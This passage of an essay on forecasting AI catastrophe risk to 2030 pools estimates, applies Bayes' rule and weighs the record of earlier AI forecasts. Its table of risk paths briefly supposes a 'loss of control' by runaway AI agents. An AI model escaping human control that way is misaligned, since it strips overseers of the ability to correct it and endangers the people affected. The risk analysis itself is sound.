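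The limits are very far apart when there are many risks. In the Delphi study, 18 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030 without new safeguards. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 equally likely risks.

| Chance of each risk | Fully dependent | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 15% | 95% |

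If the risks are independent, tripling each one raises the chance of at least one catastrophe from 60% to 95%. If each risk is held at 10%, that chance ranges from 10% to 85% depending on how the risks are related. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from their figures that at least one catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated.

Risks can be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI develops so fast that each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. If the risks are independent within each scenario, at least one catastrophe is almost certain in the fast scenario and has a 37% chance in the other. The overall chance of at least one catastrophe is then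 49%, well below the 85% for fully independent risks, because many of the catastrophes happen together in the fast scenario.

Listing many paths to an outcome can inflate its estimated probability, the reverse of the error caused by listing many steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this problem. The Delphi study put each of its 24 risks at 5% or higher, even with mitigations. Treating the risks as independent gives at least a 71% chance of one or more catastrophes, but much of that figure could come from the study's answer format.

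The worked example has only four paths. The earlier estimates for these paths used the model question's $10 billion event, so they need adjusting to LEAP's threshold.

| Path | $10 billion event | LEAP's event | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 7% | Many expensive attacks kill few people and cost less than $100 billion |
| Biological attack | 2% | 3% | Fifty deaths are enough |
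| Loss of control | 3% | 2% | Runaway agents seem likelier to cost money than lives |
| Failure of AI that people rely on | 5% | 15% | Accidents and mistaken strikes that kill 50 people are much more common than $10 billion failures |

If the paths are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.85 = 25%. It would be 15% if they were fully dependent and 27% if they never happened together. Correlation matters much less here than in the Delphi study, because a single path, at 15%, accounts for more than half of the risk. The forecaster's time is better spent refining the estimate for that path than working out how the paths are correlated.

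### Pooling three estimates

The other two inputs are 12%, from the historical record since 2012, and 15.5%, implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The 12% assumes that the coming years will be no more dangerous than the past ones. The first estimate of 20% allowed for growing danger, which the path estimate already covers.

To take the geometric mean of the odds, convert each probability to odds, multiply them, take the cube root (because there are three) and convert back:

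odds = (0.136 × 0.183 × 0.333)^(1/3) = 0.203

P = 0.203 / 1.203 = 17%

The plain average is 17.5%, so the choice of method hardly matters for these inputs. It matters a lot when estimates are far apart, like the concerned group's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration. Their average is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. If the sceptics had said 0.012%, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric result would fall to 0.5%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity as an advantage because it gives weight to experts' low probabilities.

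*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the plain average. If one of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, the average is exactly correct. It also ensures that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds (the geometric method) gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of only 97.5%. A commenter replies that averaging log odds has consistently been more accurate on single yes-or-no questions at Metaculus.

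A plain average is appropriate when the estimates come from rival models of which only one can be right, or when a decision depends on expected losses. The geometric mean suits several informed judgments of the same question, provided that none is close to zero through carelessness. A forecaster who uses it should pool the total probabilities, because pooling each path separately can produce path probabilities that are inconsistent with the total.

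Neither method is right if the estimates rest on independent evidence. Suppose the survey's experts and the person who estimated the paths both started from 12%, then learned unrelated things that moved them to 15.5% and 25%. Those shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of 1.35 and 2.44, and applying both to 12% gives 31%. Tammet and colleagues show that multiplying the odds, with a correction for the shared starting point, is correct in that situation. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that averaging double-counts the information two experts share, and so stays too close to their starting point.

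LEAP's experts and the path estimates draw on many of the same incidents and tests, so 17% is more accurate than 31%. But some of their evidence must differ, which is a reason to think 17% is more likely to be too low than too high. Organisers of forecasting tournaments sometimes correct for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, but doing so here would mistakenly lower the 17%, when any independent evidence in these estimates would raise the forecast above 12%.

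### Revising the forecast

By Bayes' rule, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a forecast of 17% to about 29%, and a ratio of 0.5 lowers it to about 9%. Suppose that in 2028 one faulty model disrupts three hospitals and utilities at once, an event to which the forecaster had assigned a ratio of 2. Over the next months, an official inquiry confirms the cause, a survey of experts shows more concern, and a newspaper finds that staff had complained about the model. Because all three reports are about the same failure, giving each its own ratio of 2 would count that failure three times and take the forecast to 62%, even with no separate revision for the failure itself.

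The forecaster should ask how much more probable each report is if a calamity is coming than if one isn't, given everything already known. If the failure gets a ratio of 2, and two of the later reports get a ratio of 1.1 each because they contain new details, the forecast is 33%.

The same mistake can enter through the inputs. If LEAP's experts raise their forecast because of the failure, the forecaster can replace the 15.5% with their new figure or apply a likelihood ratio to the pooled forecast, but doing both counts the failure twice. A practical advantage of the geometric mean is that applying a ratio of 2 to all three inputs and then pooling them gives exactly the same answer as pooling first and then applying the ratio. With plain averages, the two orders give 29.4% and 29.8%.

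Time is evidence too. If the risk is spread evenly over the four years from January 2027, and nothing has happened with *r* years left, the forecast is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.17)^(*r*/4)

The table compares this with two other assumptions. In the third column, the risk grows each year, with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total in successive years. In the last column, the yearly rate is constant but unknown, as in Sevilla and Erdil's formula, so each year without a calamity is also evidence that the rate is lower than the forecaster thought.

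| Date, with no event so far | Even risk | Growing risk | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 1 January 2028 | 13% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 January 2029 | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| 1 January 2030 | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| 1 July 2030 | 2% | 4% | 2% |

LEAP's experts seem to expect the annual risk to grow somewhat. Their answers imply a risk of roughly 3.6% a year through 2030 and 4.9% a year from 2031 through 2034, if "by 2031" and "by 2035" mean before those years begin. The risk rises more slowly than in the table, so the right path is probably between the second and third columns.

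A forecaster who still says 17% in 2030, after three quiet years, has in effect roughly quadrupled their estimate of the yearly risk and should be able to explain why. Good and bad news can also offset each other. If the forecast is 13% after a quiet 2027, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it to 23%.

The forecast probability of a calamity should stay slightly above zero on the last day, because investigators may need months to establish that AI caused a disaster in late 2030, and an earlier event may turn out to qualify.

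### What moves the result

Each row of the next table shows how the pooled forecast, which starts at 16.9%, would change if one thing were different. The decimals are included only to show small differences. The rows with the largest effects come first.

| What changes | Low case | Forecast | High case | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Likelihood ratio of 0.5 | 9.2% | Likelihood ratio of 2 | 28.9% |
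| Rule for combining the inputs | Median | 15.5% | Independent evidence, starting from 12% | 31.0% |
| Historical record | 7%, if the future is half as dangerous | 14.3% | 51%, if the record starts in late 2022 | 28.5% |
| Expert forecast | 13%, if "by 2031" includes 2031 | 15.9% | 40%, from Metaculus | 23.8% |
| Failure of AI that people rely on | 5% | 14.4% | 30% | 19.9% |
| Dependence between paths | Full | 14.1% | Never together | 17.4% |
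| Chance that cyberattackers go unnoticed | 20% | 16.1% | 60% | 17.5% |

Tripling the chance that attackers go unnoticed raises the forecast by only 1.4 points, so refining that step would be wasted effort. Whether the three estimates rest on separate evidence matters about ten times as much, and the forecaster can investigate this by reading the experts' written reasons and noting which incidents they mention.

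Pooling also makes the forecast less responsive to safeguards. If new safeguards cut the total for the four paths by 44%, the reduction that Saeri and colleagues' panel expected for dangerous capabilities, the total would fall from 25% to 14%. But the pooled forecast would fall only from 17% to 14%, because the historical and expert inputs would stay the same. If the experts had not already expected those safeguards, and the safeguards demonstrably work on every path, the forecaster should cut the whole forecast by 44%, to between 9% and 10%.

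### Publishing the forecast

A published forecast should include enough detail for a reader to recalculate it and dispute a particular input. The forecast for the worked example could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in direct losses between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030? Three named judges decide. |
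| Forecast | 17%, as of December 2026 |
| Range | 14% to 31%, from changing one input or the pooling rule, without new evidence |
| Reasons | Historical record 12%, expert survey 15.5%, four paths 25%. The largest path is the failure of AI that people rely on. |
| Trigger for raising it | One faulty model disrupts at least three critical operators at once: ratio of 2, to about 29% |
| Trigger for lowering it | Most banks, hospitals and grid operators in an exercise work for a day without their main AI supplier: ratio of 0.7, to about 12% |
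| Trigger for recalculating it | An inquiry finds that AI caused at least 50 deaths in the February 2026 school strike: the historical input becomes 32% and the forecast about 23% |
| Review dates | Every 1 January, and within a week of any trigger. With no event and no other news, the forecast falls to 13% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 5% in 2030. |

The percentages beside the triggers apply only in December 2026. After that, the forecaster applies the same ratios to the current forecast. The forecaster records each revision in a dated log with the old number, the new number and the evidence for the change, so that readers can score every version after 2030.

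## Judging how much confidence the forecast deserves

Changing one input or the pooling rule at a time moved the 17% forecast within a range of 14% to 31%. That range doesn't account for errors that all the inputs share. For instance, if nearly everyone underestimates how fast AI improves, every input could be too low. The accuracy of earlier AI forecasts gives some idea of how large such errors can be.

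### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, answers were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament that also produced estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters gave lower ones than the experts did.

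| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results may provide little more evidence than one would, because a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, could explain them all. One result would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 3 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

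The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, and raising all their technology forecasts would not have corrected their mistakes.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule gives an AI calamity a 0% chance every year and scores perfectly until one occurs, so its success is no reason to lower the 17%.

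Participants' short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100, so it did not help identify whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. However, the tournament had 38 questions, only some of them about AI, and could easily have missed a modest relationship.

A more recent set of forecasts erred in the other direction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

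The overall grade depends on how the group weights the predictions. The group averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revises the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and one of the forecasters uses 75%. The update also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the revision does not necessarily mean that progress sped up. It lists some failed predictions that have little to do with pace. China has not merged its AI projects as the scenario predicted, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI has not risen. The group is evaluating its own predictions, although it publishes them and the results for others to check.

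Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have been unstable, moving both later and earlier. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. By February 2026, those dates had moved to 2029 and 2033, according to *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a well-known 2024 essay on AI. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025, then slightly earlier in 2026. None of these forecasts can be scored until AGI arrives or the dates pass.

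LEAP may also have made an early mistake. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates for AI to beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters by July 2026. That falls short of beating them, so the experts' date is not yet wrong, but it looks too late.

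Within nine months of first being asked, the panel also raised its expectations of AI's impact in 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One revision doesn't show much, but if the next few also go up, the panel is probably reacting too slowly to new evidence, because forecasters who use all their evidence can't predict which way they will next change their minds.

Even forecasts for the coming year often fail. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But without a stated probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. The predictions would have been perfectly calibrated if each had been given a 48% chance.

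### Accuracy at five years and beyond

Philip Tetlock's original forecasting project, whose main forecasts ran for one, three or five years, found that accuracy fell as events became more distant. Experts struggled to outperform well-informed people from other fields, and to beat base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the project presented no data on longer forecasts, although people often cite his research as proof that forecasting fails beyond three to five years.

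Their later study on nuclear weapons and borders, described at the start, provides some. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast length | Nuclear specialists | Other forecasters on nuclear questions | Always predicting no new nuclear powers | All forecasters on borders | Always predicting no border change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
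| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Over five years, the period closest to a forecast for 2030, nuclear specialists scored no better than someone who always predicted no change, because only one event on the list, Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998, happened in that time. The specialists had given it an average chance of 58%, compared with 38% from the other forecasters. That is a real success, but only on a single event. The evidence of skill is better at 10 and 25 years because more countries had acquired the bomb by then.

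Sceptics object that the period was calm and the subjects changed slowly. So the results are better evidence that skilful long-range forecasting is possible than that anyone can do it for AI.

Skilled forecasters can see further ahead than others on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Applying this fivefold advantage to a four-year forecast goes far beyond the study's data, but if it held, a superforecaster would do as well as a regular forecaster looking about ten months ahead.

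### What AI forecasters add

AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters quickly. In mid-2025, Lu tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the crowd but were still well behind a group of experts (*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, 2025). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in about a year on ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues designed to compare AI systems on a standard set of questions.

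In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had argued that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Tournament results are similar. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. One winner among hundreds of entrants may be partly lucky, so comparisons between teams are more informative. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals' lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 per question in the summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish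 from zero (p = 0.935), but four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

For a forecast to 2030, the main benefit of using AI is the number of questions it can answer. A person might estimate the effect of ten indicators in a day, whereas an AI can answer thousands of conditional questions and answer them again whenever news arrives. But adding more bots doesn't add much independent evidence. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's tournament scored 12.08 points below the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots alone. Many bots use the same few language models, so their mistakes probably overlap.

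AI forecasters' record also comes from questions that resolve within months. Developers could test longer forecasts by giving a model only the information available on a past date. Hindustan Times describes forecasting companies doing this to improve their systems. A model given only documents from before December 2022 could forecast events up to the end of 2026, and researchers could score thousands of four-year forecasts immediately. The test is fair only if the model did not learn about later events in training. Developers would therefore have to train a model on old text alone, and it would probably be weaker than today's best forecasters.

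### What one outcome can prove

Suppose forecaster A gives a calamity a 2% chance by the end of 2030 and forecaster B gives it 20%. If no calamity happens, the outcome favours A by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should then give a 55% chance that A had the better estimate. If a calamity does happen, the outcome favours B by 10 to 1, and the chance that B had the better estimate rises to 91%.

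Reaching 2030 without a major AI calamity would therefore do little to show whether A or B is right. If A is right, it would take about 15 independent questions like this one to build up evidence of 10 to 1 in A's favour, compared with about eight to favour B as strongly if B is right. B needs fewer because the evidence for B comes from rare events that each provide strong evidence.

The two ends of the worked example's range, 14% and 31%, are even harder to tell apart. A calamity-free 2030 would favour 14% by only 1.25 to 1, and a calamity would favour 31% by 2.2 to 1.

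The same problem affects estimates of the risk of nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues note that we can't know whether the annual risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war would have been 28%. At the smaller risk it would have been almost 100%, about 3.6 times as high, so the absence of war is only weak evidence that the risk was the smaller one.

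In 1997 a group of nuclear specialists gave a nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and a group of other forecasters gave it 13%. No war happened, so the specialists had the better log score for their war forecasts, 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better). If a war had broken out before 2007, the same forecasts would have given the specialists the worse score, 3.21 against 2.63.

If 2030 ends without a major calamity, B can also defend the forecast by saying that people averted one. Besides the evidence needed for the model question, B's dated log should then show the forecast falling as the safeguards came into use. If B still gave 20% in late 2030, that forecast would not fit the claim that safeguards had removed most of the risk.

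### What to score before the deadline

The policy calendar and the indicators provide earlier tests, some within weeks. These tests can reveal that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but they will rarely show which of two good forecasters is better. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 independent events a 60% chance, between 8 and 16 of them will happen about 96% of the time. The test is even weaker when the events are related.

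Smaller losses can be used to test the model behind the forecast. The earlier illustration assumed 0.2 software events a year costing at least $5 billion, and that events ten times as costly are one-tenth as frequent. If that pattern extends down to $1 billion, there should be about four events costing at least that much in four years. The chance of none would be about 2%, and the chance of ten or more about 1%. Either result would be a good reason to change the model, even if no event came near $100 billion.

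Conditional forecasts need scores too. For example, a forecaster might write in 2026 that if an open-weight model successfully attacks AISI's harder cyber range, the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack within a year will double. Others can check that judgment whenever a model succeeds. One case won't be enough, but forecasters can make many such statements about smaller events.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would barely favour the superforecasters. The institute also plans to examine whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. Those findings would be more useful to forecasters in the 2030s than to anyone who has to act sooner.

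### How far to trust each kind of forecast

Confidence should depend on how often forecasters have been able to check similar forecasts. The margins below are judgments.

| Kind of question | Example | Record so far | Reasonable margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled policy | New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027: 95% | Five of eight earlier start dates held | A few percentage points weeks ahead, about 20 points years ahead |
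| Measured trend | Pace of AI progress | Too slow in 2022, too fast in 2025 | The pace could be a third lower or half as high again |
| Moderate harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in losses by the end of 2030: 17% | No clear case yet | The odds could be 2.5 times too high or too low, which gives 8% to 34% |
| Extreme tail | A tenth of humanity dies by 2030: 0.08% to 1% | Nothing to score | A factor of ten or more in either direction |

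A margin around a probability describes how far a forecaster might move after much more research. It doesn't affect the fair price of a simple bet on the event, which is still based on 17% if the right figure is equally likely to be 8% or 26%. The margin does help a forecaster decide whether to gather more evidence and how readily to accept somebody else's number. A forecaster at 17% has little reason to argue with someone at 20%, but should want to know why another person says 2%.

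The third row's range is wider than the published 14% to 31% because it allows for errors that the inputs share, such as a misjudgment of AI progress like the one in 2022.

### Whether tail probabilities mean anything

Some critics think the last row should have no numbers, because a probability is meaningful only if it rests on a record of similar cases, and no such record can exist for the death of a tenth of humanity. If one person says 0.1% and another says 5%, reaching the end of 2030 without such a catastrophe favours the first forecast by only 1.05 to 1. Calibration on other questions doesn't help much, because even telling a true 0.1% from 1% with odds of 10 to 1 would take about 340 independent questions, and few people have answered that many about events so rare.

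The numbers also depend on how researchers ask for them. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, forecasters used a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were 0. We can't tell from those answers whether people believed 0.1% or 1%. We can't tell from the Delphi panel's answers either, because its five-level scale may have raised the estimates.

Very small estimates are also weak because the argument behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the risk is really 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.06%, six times the original figure, and most of it comes from a possible mistake that the analysis did not consider.

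According to Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics worry that such research offers false reassurance that people can know the unknowable. Skilled forecasters may even be more vulnerable than others if their methods suit a world where most things change slowly. Researchers who favour forecasting accept part of this criticism. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock write in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find.

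The reply is that governments have to decide anyway. If each death is counted as a $10 million loss, an event killing a million people would cost $10 trillion. A $10 billion safety programme that removed a tenth of the risk of such an event would be worth its price if the risk were above 1%. A minister who rejects the programme as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if no one has estimated it. The minister only has to judge whether the risk is above 1%, which doesn't require a precise estimate.

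If a calamity would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, the same programme would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 80,000. Every estimate reported earlier is higher than that, so the disagreement between 0.08% and 1% would not change the decision.

Critics reply, with good reason, that almost any programme passes this test when the stakes are so large. If the risk is 0.1%, a $10 billion programme pays for itself by removing just one eight-hundredth of it, and nobody can measure a reduction that small. The probability of the calamity may justify taking the risk seriously, but we can't use it to choose which of two programmes to fund. Evidence for that choice has to come from tests of the safeguards, such as planting sabotage attempts or running a hospital for a day without its AI supplier.

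Critics can also avoid relying on tail probabilities by favouring measures that would help with ordinary accidents too. Backup systems for hospitals and faster repair of software flaws would be worth having even if AI never threatened millions of lives. This approach fails for expensive measures whose main benefit is preventing the worst outcomes, such as pausing frontier training for several years. For those, a government has to judge whether the risk is closer to 0.01% or 10%, but it should not act on a claim that the risk has fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%.
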